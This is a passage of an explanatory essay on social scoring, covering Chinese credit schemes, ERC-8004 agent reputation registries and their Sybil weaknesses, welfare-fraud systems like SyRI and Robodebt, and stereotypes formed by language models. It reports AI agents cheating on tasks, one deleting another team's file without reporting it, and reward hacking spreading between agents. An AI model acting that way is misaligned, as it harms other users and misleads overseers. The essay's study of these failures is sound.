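Local points schemes come closest to the popular picture of social credit. The one in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, is the most famous, but such schemes are rare. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI of work by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 among about 330 cities. Liu and Rona-Tas studied one in a city of a million people, which they call "Meritown". Officials treat the scheme as a national model. The researchers analysed its 2019 rules and 45 other policy documents,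 observed three communities and conducted more than 100 interviews between 2019 and 2022.

Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 take them away. The data come from banks, the traffic police and other agencies, and from neighbourhood and village staff who report, for example, how people dispose of rubbish. The score puts each resident on one of eight levels, from AAA to D. People at the top get perks such as cheaper heating, and those at the bottom face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

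Adding all conduct into a single score lets good acts cancel out bad ones. Abusing a family member deducts 50 points, and 300 hours of volunteering adds 50. A man who does both has the same score as a neighbour who has done neither, although most people would judge the two very differently.

About two-thirds of the acts the scheme punishes were already against some law or regulation, so much of the scheme adds a second penalty. The other acts concern morals, manners and politics. Political acts make up the largest share, 25%, of the 71 severe offences that immediately lower a resident's level. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal but embarrasses local officials. A resident who has cheated no one can therefore get a low score for petitioning.

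Officials can change the rules quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they took 10 points from people who didn't wear a mask and awarded up to 100 points for helping with disease control. The effects differ between groups. By the researchers' count, rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents face 12% of the penalties and get 48% of the opportunities. Government staff can earn more points than others, but they lose points for playing cards at work.

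Since 2020, Meritown's public servants have had to earn points by volunteering each year to stay eligible for promotion. The scheme probably gets them to volunteer, but an official who sweeps a park to get promoted has not necessarily become more public-spirited. The study provides strong evidence about what the rules reward and punish, but weaker evidence about how often staff apply each rule or how residents would have behaved without the scheme.

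### Hospital credit in Xiamen

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, uses a personal score called the Egret score to offer conveniences, including one for medical patients. Patients in China often have to pay a deposit before treatment and queue again to settle the bill. Xiamen combines the score with a credit line from a financial institution so that enrolled patients don't have to pay in advance.

By the end of July 2026, 67 public medical institutions had joined and 999,000 residents had enrolled, Fujian Daily reports. The scheme offered them more than 1.08 billion yuan of credit, or about 1,080 yuan (roughly $155) each. Officials say it has saved residents more than 14 million minutes, or only about 14 minutes per person. The credit probably matters more than the time to someone who is ill and short of cash.

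The scheme benefits people who qualify, but it could disadvantage those who don't. If hospitals came to treat advance payment as a sign of a bad score, they might become suspicious of patients who offer to pay upfront. Nothing suggests that this has happened in Xiamen. A hospital could avoid the problem by billing everyone after treatment, but it would then have to bear the losses from unpaid bills or find someone else to cover them.

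Fujian's social credit regulation, in force since 16 September 2026, applies to schemes like this and to the province's blacklists. It requires a catalogue of the information that public bodies may use, procedures for objections, credit repair and complaints, and proportionate penalties for people on the courts' list. It is too early to know how well officials follow it. A provincial association that promotes honesty wants organisations to share credit information and accept each other's ratings, which would give a mistake in one rating more chances to cause harm.

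### What the Chinese public thinks

*Open Sesame*, Koetse's article on Chinese social media, found that users seemed to pay more attention to the social credit system's advantages than its burdens, though foreign reports often assume that Chinese people must resent it. The finding is plausible, since far more people can hope for a discount than have ever defied a court. Creditors who have waited years to be paid may also be glad that their debtors are barred from flying.

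Social media posts are not a representative sample, because platforms in China censor political criticism and people on a blacklist have good reason not to advertise it. Xiamen's 999,000 enrolments show demand for easier hospital payments rather than approval of scoring. A good survey would ask separately about court blacklists, points schemes and commercial scores, and compare people who have lost something under them with people who have only heard of them.

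### Adding AI to the ratings

In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of what AI could do to such ratings. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) describes his argument, drawing on a report in the South China Morning Post. Lin expects AI to help agencies assess risks, work more efficiently and direct public resources to those who need them. He cites a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to identify people on low incomes so that officials can deliver welfare to them.

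Lin also warns of opaque decisions, discrimination and large-scale surveillance. Poor data or a badly designed model could produce unfair ratings. A rating can affect a person's healthcare, borrowing and access to government programmes even if it doesn't formally change their legal rights. These effects are hard to challenge, because a citizen who waits longer for help may have no official decision to appeal. Detailed profiles could also turn a tool for managing risk into one for monitoring behaviour. Lin recommends transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on administrative power.

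The study makes a legal argument and does not measure what AI has done, but its warning seems reasonable given the limits on enforcement in Meritown, where neighbourhood staff can report only what they see and have other work to do. If software could detect the same behaviour from cameras and phone records, officials could enforce a new rule against a million people on the day they wrote it. The Anhui example also involves a difficult trade-off, because a database that is good at finding poor families who need help contains much of what an official would need to watch them.

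### What carries over to AI agents

China's experience is good evidence of what happens when a state controls the lists. The central government has capped penalties and given people a way to get off the lists, while officials in Meritown used their discretion to punish petitioners. Residents had little power over either decision. A government with the authority to have a debt removed from every agency's records can also use that authority to keep it there.

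China's system is much weaker evidence about an economy run by AI agents. A judge decides that Chen owes the money, village staff report the rubbish, and ministries negotiate over who will punish whom. None of them would lose customers by being lenient, but competing lenders or landlords might. If each lender or landlord used its own agent, a central bank notice would not necessarily make them all stop using an old record.

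The courts' list does show that excluding people takes little technology. Chen's landlord could turn her away using only a published list with her name on it, without a sophisticated model of her character. If he had an AI agent, it could check every applicant against the list in seconds.

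## Trust scores that AI agents give each other

Courts and ministries put people on Chinese blacklists after looking into their cases. AI agents that trade with strangers often have no such authority to consult. Suppose a publisher's agent is buying a $5 translation and finds a hundred sellers, all agents it has never dealt with. Suing a bad translator in another country would cost far more than $5, so the agent has to judge beforehand which sellers are likely to do the work.

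Agents differ a great deal in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The AI security start-up Gray Swan included a test of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model faced 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

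If those rates held in trade, a buyer who gave ten jobs to an agent running on Astra would have a 92% chance of not being cheated on any of them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chance would be about one in 20,000. The rates may not hold, because Gray Swan tests agents working for their own users rather than selling to strangers. A buyer also can't learn much from the developer's name, since Google models have rates as different as 8.0% and 62.8%, and a seller could lie about which model it uses. The obvious thing for a buyer to check is the experience of earlier customers.

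### How ERC-8004 works

The best-known attempt to collect that experience is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the blockchain Ethereum. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single operator can rewrite it. People and agents use it through accounts called wallets, and anyone can open as many as they like. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The system has three registries, each run by a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain.

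The *identity registry* gives each agent a number. An owner who registers an agent receives a digital token, which points to a file with the agent's name, what it does and where other software can reach it. The owner can leave the file blank and can sell the token. The registry does not check whether the description is true.

The *reputation registry* stores feedback. After a job, the customer's wallet submits the agent's ID number, a value such as 85, and tags for what the value measures, such as "quality" or "speed". The customer can add a link to a longer report, which may include proof of payment. The customer can later revoke the feedback, but it stays visible and is marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the customer got a refund.

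The contract doesn't compute an official score from the ratings. Software can request an average from it but must specify whose ratings to include, so two buyers can get different scores for the same agent. The designers expected other services to determine which reviewers are trustworthy.

Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has approved. An owner can get round this rule by rating the agent from another wallet. Doing so from many wallets creates Sybil identities, which are false identities that one party runs to look like a crowd. A stricter draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the agent to authorise each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the deployed version has neither restriction. Even the stricter draft warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and an agent could have avoided criticism under it by withholding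 permission from difficult customers.

The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job, putting down a deposit that it forfeits if its verdict proves wrong, or it might verify a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. A developer in the thread *ERC-8004* on the forum Ethereum Magicians describes one such system, which locks up both the customer's payment and the worker's deposit while anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This suits calculations better than translations, because two good translations can differ in every sentence.

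### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of them, so buyers could rely only on the feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
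|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with evidence of a payment or task | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
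| Rated agents that keep any rating without them | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the total across blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October. Most of the registered agents are little more than reserved numbers, so the total is a poor measure of how many are in business.

Hardly any of the feedback comes with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a record from the day after the launch, in which the reviewer gave an agent 80 and wrote, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The reviewer didn't mention any job that the agent did.

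Honest customers might not bother to attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the kind that x402, the web payment standard, uses there. Only 6.2% had done so during the study period. Some of the rest may have tried a free service or paid in another way, but this seems very unlikely to explain the other 94%.

To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers whose funds came from a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, because a company might set up wallets for employees who each have their own opinion. But reviewers in the largest groups also went from agent to agent leaving the same scores under the same tags, which looks much more like software than like independent customers.

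Without the flagged reviewers, about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents (17.5%) still have a rating. The share is much higher on Ethereum, where posting feedback costs more, though the study does not show that cost is the reason. The remaining ratings may be fake, since a careful attacker would fund each wallet from a different source.

It is also unclear how much of this feedback comes from agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely rated each other and that most of the feedback came from ordinary wallets. Agents can use ordinary wallets, so some of these reviewers may be agents.

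### The price of a passing score

Suppose buyers' agents accept only sellers with an average rating of at least 90 out of 100. A seller with a single rating of 82 is rejected. Its owner then opens a second wallet and uses it to submit a false rating of 100, which raises the average to 91, and the seller is accepted.

A seller with fifty ratings of 82 is harder to promote. With *n* ratings, a mean of *m* and a pass mark of 90, the number of false 100s it needs is

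*k* = *n* × (90 − *m*) ÷ (100 − 90), rounded up.

That gives 50 × 8 ÷ 10, or 40 false ratings. Real customers then contribute 4,100 points and false ones 4,000, and dividing the total of 8,100 by 90 ratings gives an average of 90.

Posting forty false ratings would cost $2.20 on Ethereum or about 11 cents on Base, based on the median costs of $0.055 and $0.0027 per rating that Xiong and colleagues report. Most sellers' scores can be changed with fewer. Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, one false rating of 100 was enough for the median agent on each blockchain to reach a score of 90.

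The figure of forty also assumes a maximum of 100, which the deployed contract doesn't impose, so a single rating of 490 would have the same effect. Buyers' software can ignore such values, as some services do, but it then has to work out what the remaining numbers mean. Reviewers use the tag "review" for scores out of 5 as well as out of 100, so a perfect 5 can lower an average of 82. Other reviewers record an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field.

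Attacking a rival takes fewer false ratings than promoting oneself. If a seller has fifty ratings of 95, three false zeros bring the mean below 90. If the score were the median instead, the attacker would need fifty zeros. Using the median would help much less against self-promotion, raising the number of false 100s needed from forty to fifty.

Nobody knows how much money buyers have lost to false ratings. Xiong and colleagues did not measure losses, and the sums at stake were small. The median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received $0.70 in total, though that is 259 times the cost of a false rating there.

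### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to give some reviewers less weight. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* explains that the company's website for browsing the registries penalises feedback from wallets with little history. If each new wallet counted for a tenth of an established one, forty false ratings of 100 would lift the seller with fifty ratings from 82 to only about 83. The owner could regain the full effect by using 400 new wallets, which would cost just over a dollar on Base, or by waiting for the original forty to age. The penalty would also leave honest customers with new wallets almost no say.

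Weight can also depend on who vouches for whom. A separate proposal on Ethereum's standards site would let an agent trust a stranger through a chain of other agents, provided that every link meets a minimum level of trust. False wallets can't connect themselves to that agent just by vouching for each other. But an honest newcomer may not be connected either, and one connected agent that vouches carelessly is enough to let the false wallets in.

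*Proof of payment* would tie each rating to a purchase. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a settled payment or a completed task. This would exclude reviewers who never bought anything, but an owner could pay his own agent $5 from a second wallet, post a positive review and send the money back, losing only the network fees. If the marketplace took a 10% commission, forty such reviews would cost him another $20, but honest customers would pay the commission too. Xiong and colleagues also suggest a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their feedback. This would deter some dishonest reviewers, but probably also some customers who have a genuine complaint and don't want to argue about it.

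With *verified identity*, influence would depend on how many people own the wallets. If all forty wallets belonged to one verified person and counted as one reviewer, the seller's average would rise only to 82.4. Someone would have to check identities, and people without documents might be unable to take part. Public records also reveal who bought what from whom. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a cryptographic remedy that lets reviewers submit feedback nobody can link to their wallets, while still preventing them from using the same credential twice.

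AgentValve limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Zhang and colleagues represent trust as links between agents, each with a limit in dollars. A payment goes through only if a path of links from buyer to seller has enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees it for another payment, and negative feedback permanently removes it.

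Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudulent seller. The seller then creates 10,000 false agents that trust each other for $1,000 apiece. Any payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers together have at most $20 at risk with the group. The group can raise that limit only by persuading honest agents to extend more trust, for example by doing good work for a while.

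A malicious buyer could also attack the system by leaving bad feedback to use up honest agents' capacity. AgentValve makes this expensive by letting buyers gain capacity only through payments to honest sellers that end in positive feedback, and by limiting the length of paths. With a limit of five links, an attacker could destroy at most $4 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it had paid to honest sellers.

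Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with up to 10,000 simulated Sybil identities. The losses at risk stayed within the limit, which is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but real owners may set their limits badly. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which hardly matters for a $50 job but could triple the price of a 10-cent one. New sellers must pay a fee for their first link, which comes from one of a few founding members the system assumes are honest.

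### When honest ratings mislead

Even genuine ratings can mislead if an agent changes after earning them. Suppose the translation agent has fifty happy customers, and then its owner switches to a cheaper model that cheats more often. The agent keeps its number and its ratings. An AI developer pointed out in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that an agent's identity does not include the language model it uses. The owner could also sell the token, along with its ratings, to someone who plans to use the agent differently.

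An agent's behaviour can change even if its model and owner stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Among agents then given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty.

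After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. These agents worked in teams on shared tasks, and agents that compete for customers may see less of each other's work. Still, a buyer who relies on a seller's record should probably also ask whom the seller has been working with. A detailed bad review might even do harm if it explained to other agents how the cheat worked.

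### When the party rated is a person

An owner whose agent has a bad record can register a new one for the price of a transaction. Buyers therefore have good reason to distrust agents with no record, which hurts honest newcomers. A person applying for a flat can't abandon her record after cheating someone, which makes it more informative than an agent's but also makes mistakes much more serious.

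People also have few ratings. Suppose three landlords give the tenant 95 and a fourth gives her zero after a quarrel about repairs. Her mean falls to about 71. To get back to 90, she would need eight more landlords to give her 100 each, which would take 16 years if she moved every two years. Her median would stay at 95. The choice between mean and median matters more to her than to a busy translation agent, which could collect eight ratings in an afternoon.

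Some defences against false agents would make her position worse. A system that identifies the person behind each wallet stops her from posing as forty customers, but it can also attach her agent's record to her. If the agent on her phone books ten viewings and cancels nine, landlords may conclude that she is unreliable. Under ERC-8004's rules, she could reply to a bad rating, but only the reviewer could revoke the rating, and nobody could delete it. China's credit repair rules are more forgiving in this respect, since they take many old records off public display.

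The tenant would be better off if the landlord limited the possible loss instead of judging her character. A landlord who holds two months' rent as a deposit has less need to know what a tenant's last employer thought of her. However, a deposit shuts out tenants who have paid reliably for years but have no savings, and a good record may be all they can offer.

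## How a social score could arise without anyone designing it

*Implicit social scoring* arises when many systems reuse each other's judgements of a person, until one early judgement affects much of what she can get. It has no designer, unlike the rating systems described so far, each of which was designed by a bank, a city government or a group of blockchain developers.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin describe how a social score might arise in a welfare state without anyone designing it. They extrapolate from the problems of simpler welfare software and from research on how groups of agents settle on shared norms. They knew of no welfare system that uses interacting agents, and they don't claim that the scenario is inevitable.

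### A cleaner applies for housing benefit

In the scenario, people's agents claim benefits for them, and the agencies' agents check the claims, make payments, ask for evidence and look for fraud. Suppose a cleaner applies for housing benefit after losing half her hours. The housing agency's agent estimates how likely she is to be cheating. The law may forbid the agent from considering her ethnicity, but her postcode, schooling and online activity can together act as a proxy for it. She lives in a district with many immigrants, and the agent labels her "high risk".

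The housing agency passes this label to the tax office and the employment service without the data behind it or the model's error rate. The agency may have meant only that her claim deserved a second look, but the other two offices store the label as if it were a fact like her age.

The other agencies' agents also assess her themselves. Because they use similar data and models, they tend to reach the same result, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. Human supervisors could still catch the mistake, but Darius and colleagues expect them to be few, busy and inclined to trust the software.

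The shared judgement then affects who gets help. The cleaner faces more requests for documents, slower payments and perhaps a home visit, while people with a "low risk" label get less paperwork. The results of the extra checks can also seem to justify them. Suppose 1% of claimants cheat in both her district and a richer one, and investigators check 2,000 people in hers and 200 in the other. They will find about 20 cheats in her district and two in the richer one. Her district will look ten times worse to anyone who ignores the difference in the number of checks.

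Finally, people stop trusting the agencies. The cleaner might not apply for a school materials grant because she doesn't want another investigation. If many people do the same, the agency may conclude that fewer families need the grant and cut the grant's budget. Better-off people can avoid much of this because they rarely use the subsidised programmes that keep records on participants.

The early steps are the most plausible, because governments already share data between agencies and use software to look for fraud. The later steps require a mistake to go uncorrected for a long time, even though courts, journalists and voters could expose it. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance of happening. Darius and colleagues give no probabilities.

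### One mistake that looks like five

Agreement between agencies is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose an agency tests 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 (1%) cheat. The test catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so it flags 9,000 cheats and 49,500 innocent people. Only about 15% of the people flagged are cheats, even though the test is right about 95% of the time, because innocent people far outnumber cheats.

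If five other agencies copy the flag, 49,500 innocent people appear to have been confirmed as cheats five times. The copies add no new information, so cheats still make up 15% of the people flagged. If five agencies instead ran their own tests, and the tests made mistakes independently, an innocent person's chance of failing all five would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million.

| | Innocent people with five flags | Cheats with five flags | Share who are cheats |
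|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one test | 49,500 | 9,000 | 15% |
| Five independent tests | 0.3 expected | About 5,900 | Almost 100% |

With independent tests, about 4,100 cheats would escape if the agencies acted only against people with all five flags, compared with 1,000 under the single test.

Real systems would probably fall in between. If each further test repeated an earlier mistake 60% of the time, about 6,400 innocent people would get five flags. An official who sees five flags on the cleaner's file can't tell from the flags alone whether they provide as much evidence as five independent tests or only one.

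### What the Dutch court found about SyRI

The main real-world example in the Fraunhofer scenario is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. In February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the rules for using it because they violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judgment is a useful check on the scenario.

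Agencies that wanted to use SyRI asked a minister to approve a project. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A separate foundation replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone above a cut-off. One possible sign was a bank balance that had grown extremely fast in a year. Government analysts then examined the flagged cases by name and decided which to report to the agencies.

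The court agreed that fighting fraud was a good reason to process data. But the state kept the model secret, arguing that people could otherwise game it. The court therefore couldn't check how the model worked, and struggled to see how people could defend themselves against a report. The state didn't have to tell them that a report existed, though they could ask.

| Claim about SyRI in the scenario | What the judgment supports |
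|---|---|
| It did not officially process ethnicity or gender | The law allowed data on gender, and on whether someone had to take a civic integration course |
| Living in certain neighbourhoods raised a person's risk score | Agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but the scoring model was secret |
| It systematically disadvantaged vulnerable groups | There was a risk of bias, but the court did not find that discrimination had occurred |
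| Agencies could pass on its risk assessments | Participating agencies received reports, and the police and prosecutors could ask for them |
| People did not learn about their assessments | The state had no duty to notify them individually |

The judgment shows only that agencies chose to run SyRI in poor districts. Someone in a rich district could have had the same suspicious bank balance and never faced the test. Deleting postcodes from the model would help if it gave points for a bad postcode, but would not have changed where agencies ran it.

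SyRI is also weak evidence for the agreement stage. Its reports gave agencies the analysis as well as a label, and the agencies could not base a penalty on a report alone. The court did not find that other systems had copied SyRI's judgements or treated them as confirmation of their own. It knew of only five projects under the 2014 law. Darius and colleagues use SyRI more convincingly to illustrate secrecy and the transfer of reports.

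### How Robodebt misused a correct number

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a figure that is right for one agency can be wrong for another. The government used income averaging to compare the income people had reported with tax office data, and sent out debt notices (The New Daily, 2023).

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. He reports no income for those months, and the tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Both records are accurate, but the annual figure doesn't show when he earned the money. Averaging it over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so he seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

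*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to the paper, the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or nearly A$2,000 each. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has since cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the debts were supposed to be worth.

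Officials designed Robodebt, and it calculated debts rather than rating people, so it was not implicit social scoring. It does support the scenario's claim that data can become misleading when it moves without its context, and it partly supports the claim about trust. According to the call for an inquiry, which argued against the scheme, Robodebt made people less willing to deal with government services or trust them.

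The scheme also continued long after people noticed the problem. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. It reduced the debts to zero the following year.

### Language models that invent stereotypes

Robodebt's mistake came from a simple calculation that anyone could check once they knew about it. Language models can form harmful rules that nobody wrote. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists had run with people.

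The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, one person from each village applies, and the player chooses one. A good hire earns a point. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

Suppose a model hires a doctor from the Tufa village and the hire succeeds. It then has a reason to choose a Tufa for the next medical job, and little reason to find out how someone from the Weki village would do. If a Weki happens to succeed as a janitor, the model may keep giving Wekis cleaning jobs. Any way of choosing would earn about 36 points out of 40, so stereotyping the villages doesn't lower the model's score, and its employer would see nothing wrong in the results.

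The models sorted the villages into different jobs more strongly than human players did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that OpenAI's o3 was the worst of the 15 models the researchers tested. o3 dates from 2025, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

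In another version of the game, each village was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success, and worst at another, with a 75% chance. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played 40 rounds and then had to pick the best village for each type of job. They picked correctly 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and picked the worst village 23.3% of the time. Playing 80 rounds didn't help. The models had formed preferences without learning the real differences between villages.

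Telling the models to be fair helped much less than changing what earned them points. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus for variety. The first hire from a village in a type of job earned a full point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. Almost all the models then spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have, although Gemini remained biased. Such a bonus would be harder to justify where the groups do differ in ability, because it could lead to worse hires.

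Real job applications include more information than the applicant's village. In a similar game about resettling refugees, most models relied less on ethnic group when they were also given people's age and education. The hiring game may therefore exaggerate how much a model would stereotype applicants with full CVs. But an agent that looks for fraud has much the same incentive to stereotype. If it finds something in its first few checks in the cleaner's district, it has a reason to keep checking there and may never learn what it would have found elsewhere.

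Other experiments tested models' existing biases. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined hiring decisions by 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied models that anyone can download and found that non-white candidates had an advantage when a job advert used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it used coded language about cultural fit. An employer could therefore change who gets the job, without realising it, by choosing another model or rewriting the advert.

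Models may also favor applicants whose agents write for them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions. The models tended to choose items with AI-written descriptions over items with human-written ones. They were not judging people, so the result may not carry over to welfare claims. If it does, claimants who write their own letters would do worse than those whose agents write for them.

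### Four ways to stop a flag from spreading

Darius and colleagues do not test any remedies, but the numbers and the two welfare cases suggest what several could achieve. The simplest is to record the source alongside each flag. The tax office could then see that all five flags on the cleaner's file came from one test by the housing agency, and would count them once. It could also look up the test's record and learn that only 15% of the people the test flags are cheats.

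This would not catch every copy, because a flag can cause new problems that look like separate evidence. Suppose the housing agency's flag leads to a demand for twelve documents within a week, and the cleaner misses the deadline. The employment service sees an accurate record of a missed deadline, from a different source than the original flag. To recognise the connection, it would have to collect more information about her to learn why she missed it.

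Expiry dates also help only if they stay with the flag. The Hague District Court notes that the government could keep a SyRI report for no more than two years. Suppose five agencies copied a report in turn, each a month before the previous copy expired, and each started a new two-year period. The flag would then last for 11 years and seven months. Counting from the date of the original test would prevent this. But an expiry date doesn't help someone who needs rent money next week, and it doesn't remove what a model has learned. The SyRI rules allowed analysts to adjust the risk model based on how earlier reports had turned out, so a report could influence later decisions even after it was deleted.

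Using varied models could greatly reduce mistakes. In the example of a million people, suppose a second agency runs an independent test on the 58,500 people flagged by the first. If that test is equally accurate, it will flag 8,100 of the cheats but only 2,475 of the innocent people. Cheats would then make up 77% of the people flagged by both tests, compared with 15% of those flagged by the first.

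However, models from different companies may not be independent. The study of 29 models suggests that many of them could penalize a disabled applicant similarly. Using different models also can't correct a mistake in data they all use. If every agency's model had received the averaged income figures from Robodebt, all of them might have concluded that the man was hiding A$13,000.

The hiring game suggests that separate experience may matter as well as separate design. Two copies of the same model could form different stereotypes if their first few hires turned out differently, so one might hire an applicant the other had rejected. Copies that learned from a shared record would be more likely to form the same stereotype. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

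People's own agents could also contest decisions for them. Under Robodebt, some people could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An agent could have answered at once, with payslips showing when its user had worked.

But appeals could overwhelm the agencies. If all 58,500 flagged people, including the cheats, had agents that appealed, the agency would need 54 officials to clear the appeals within a year, assuming each official reviewed five cases a day for 220 days. If the agency gave the job to the model that made the original flags, it would save the cost of those officials but probably repeat many of the mistakes.

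Winning an appeal may also change nothing for anyone else. *Like reading your own obituary*, an article in The Canberra Times, reports that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on an Australian appeals tribunal, ruled five times in one year that Robodebt was unlawful. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The scheme continued, and the government did not renew his appointment.

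Collective cases achieved more. Civil society groups, supported by a trade union, brought the case that ended SyRI, and a class action led to the 2020 settlement over Robodebt. People's agents could make such cases easier to start by comparing decisions across many users. With Robodebt, they might have noticed early that thousands of people had debts based on the same averaging error, but only if those people had agreed to let their agents share their income details.

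## Who would control the scores

People who got Robodebt notices could at least sue the Australian government. The tenant who lost the flat would first have to work out who had decided against her. Control over a score consists of five powers:

- choosing the *target*, meaning what the score should predict;
- choosing the *data*;
- setting the *threshold* that a person has to reach;
- attaching *consequences* to the result;
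- hearing *appeals*.

### One refusal, several deciders

In the tenant's case, no single party holds all five.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Target | Her bank chose missed payments, and her employer chose reliability at work |
| Data | Her employer counted unplanned leave, and the landlord's agent chose which scores to request |
| Threshold | The landlord's agent ranked the applicants, so the best rival set the bar |
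| Consequences | The landlord made the flat depend on the scores |
| Appeals | Her employer could correct its rating, but nobody reviews the refusal |

Suppose the landlord's agent averages three scores out of 100. The tenant gets 90 from her bank, 95 from her past landlords and 40 from her employer. Her average is 75, and she loses the flat to someone with 80. If her employer had ignored the weeks when her father was ill and given her 70, she would have averaged 85 and got the flat. The employer doesn't care who lives there, yet its choice of data decided who got the flat. The landlord could also have changed the result by not asking for the employer's score.

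### States

No company can attach consequences as severe as a state's. China's courts bar debtors from flying, and its central government decides which penalties other agencies may use. A government that held all five powers could use them to stay in office, for example by lowering its opponents' scores, much as Meritown took points from petitioners.

Courts and voters can limit this. A Dutch court struck down the SyRI rules even though the state kept the risk model secret. The tenant could leave her bank more easily than her country, but she has no vote on who runs the bank. States also depend on others for data and may not be well organised. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged that the government had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies.

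### Payment networks and platforms

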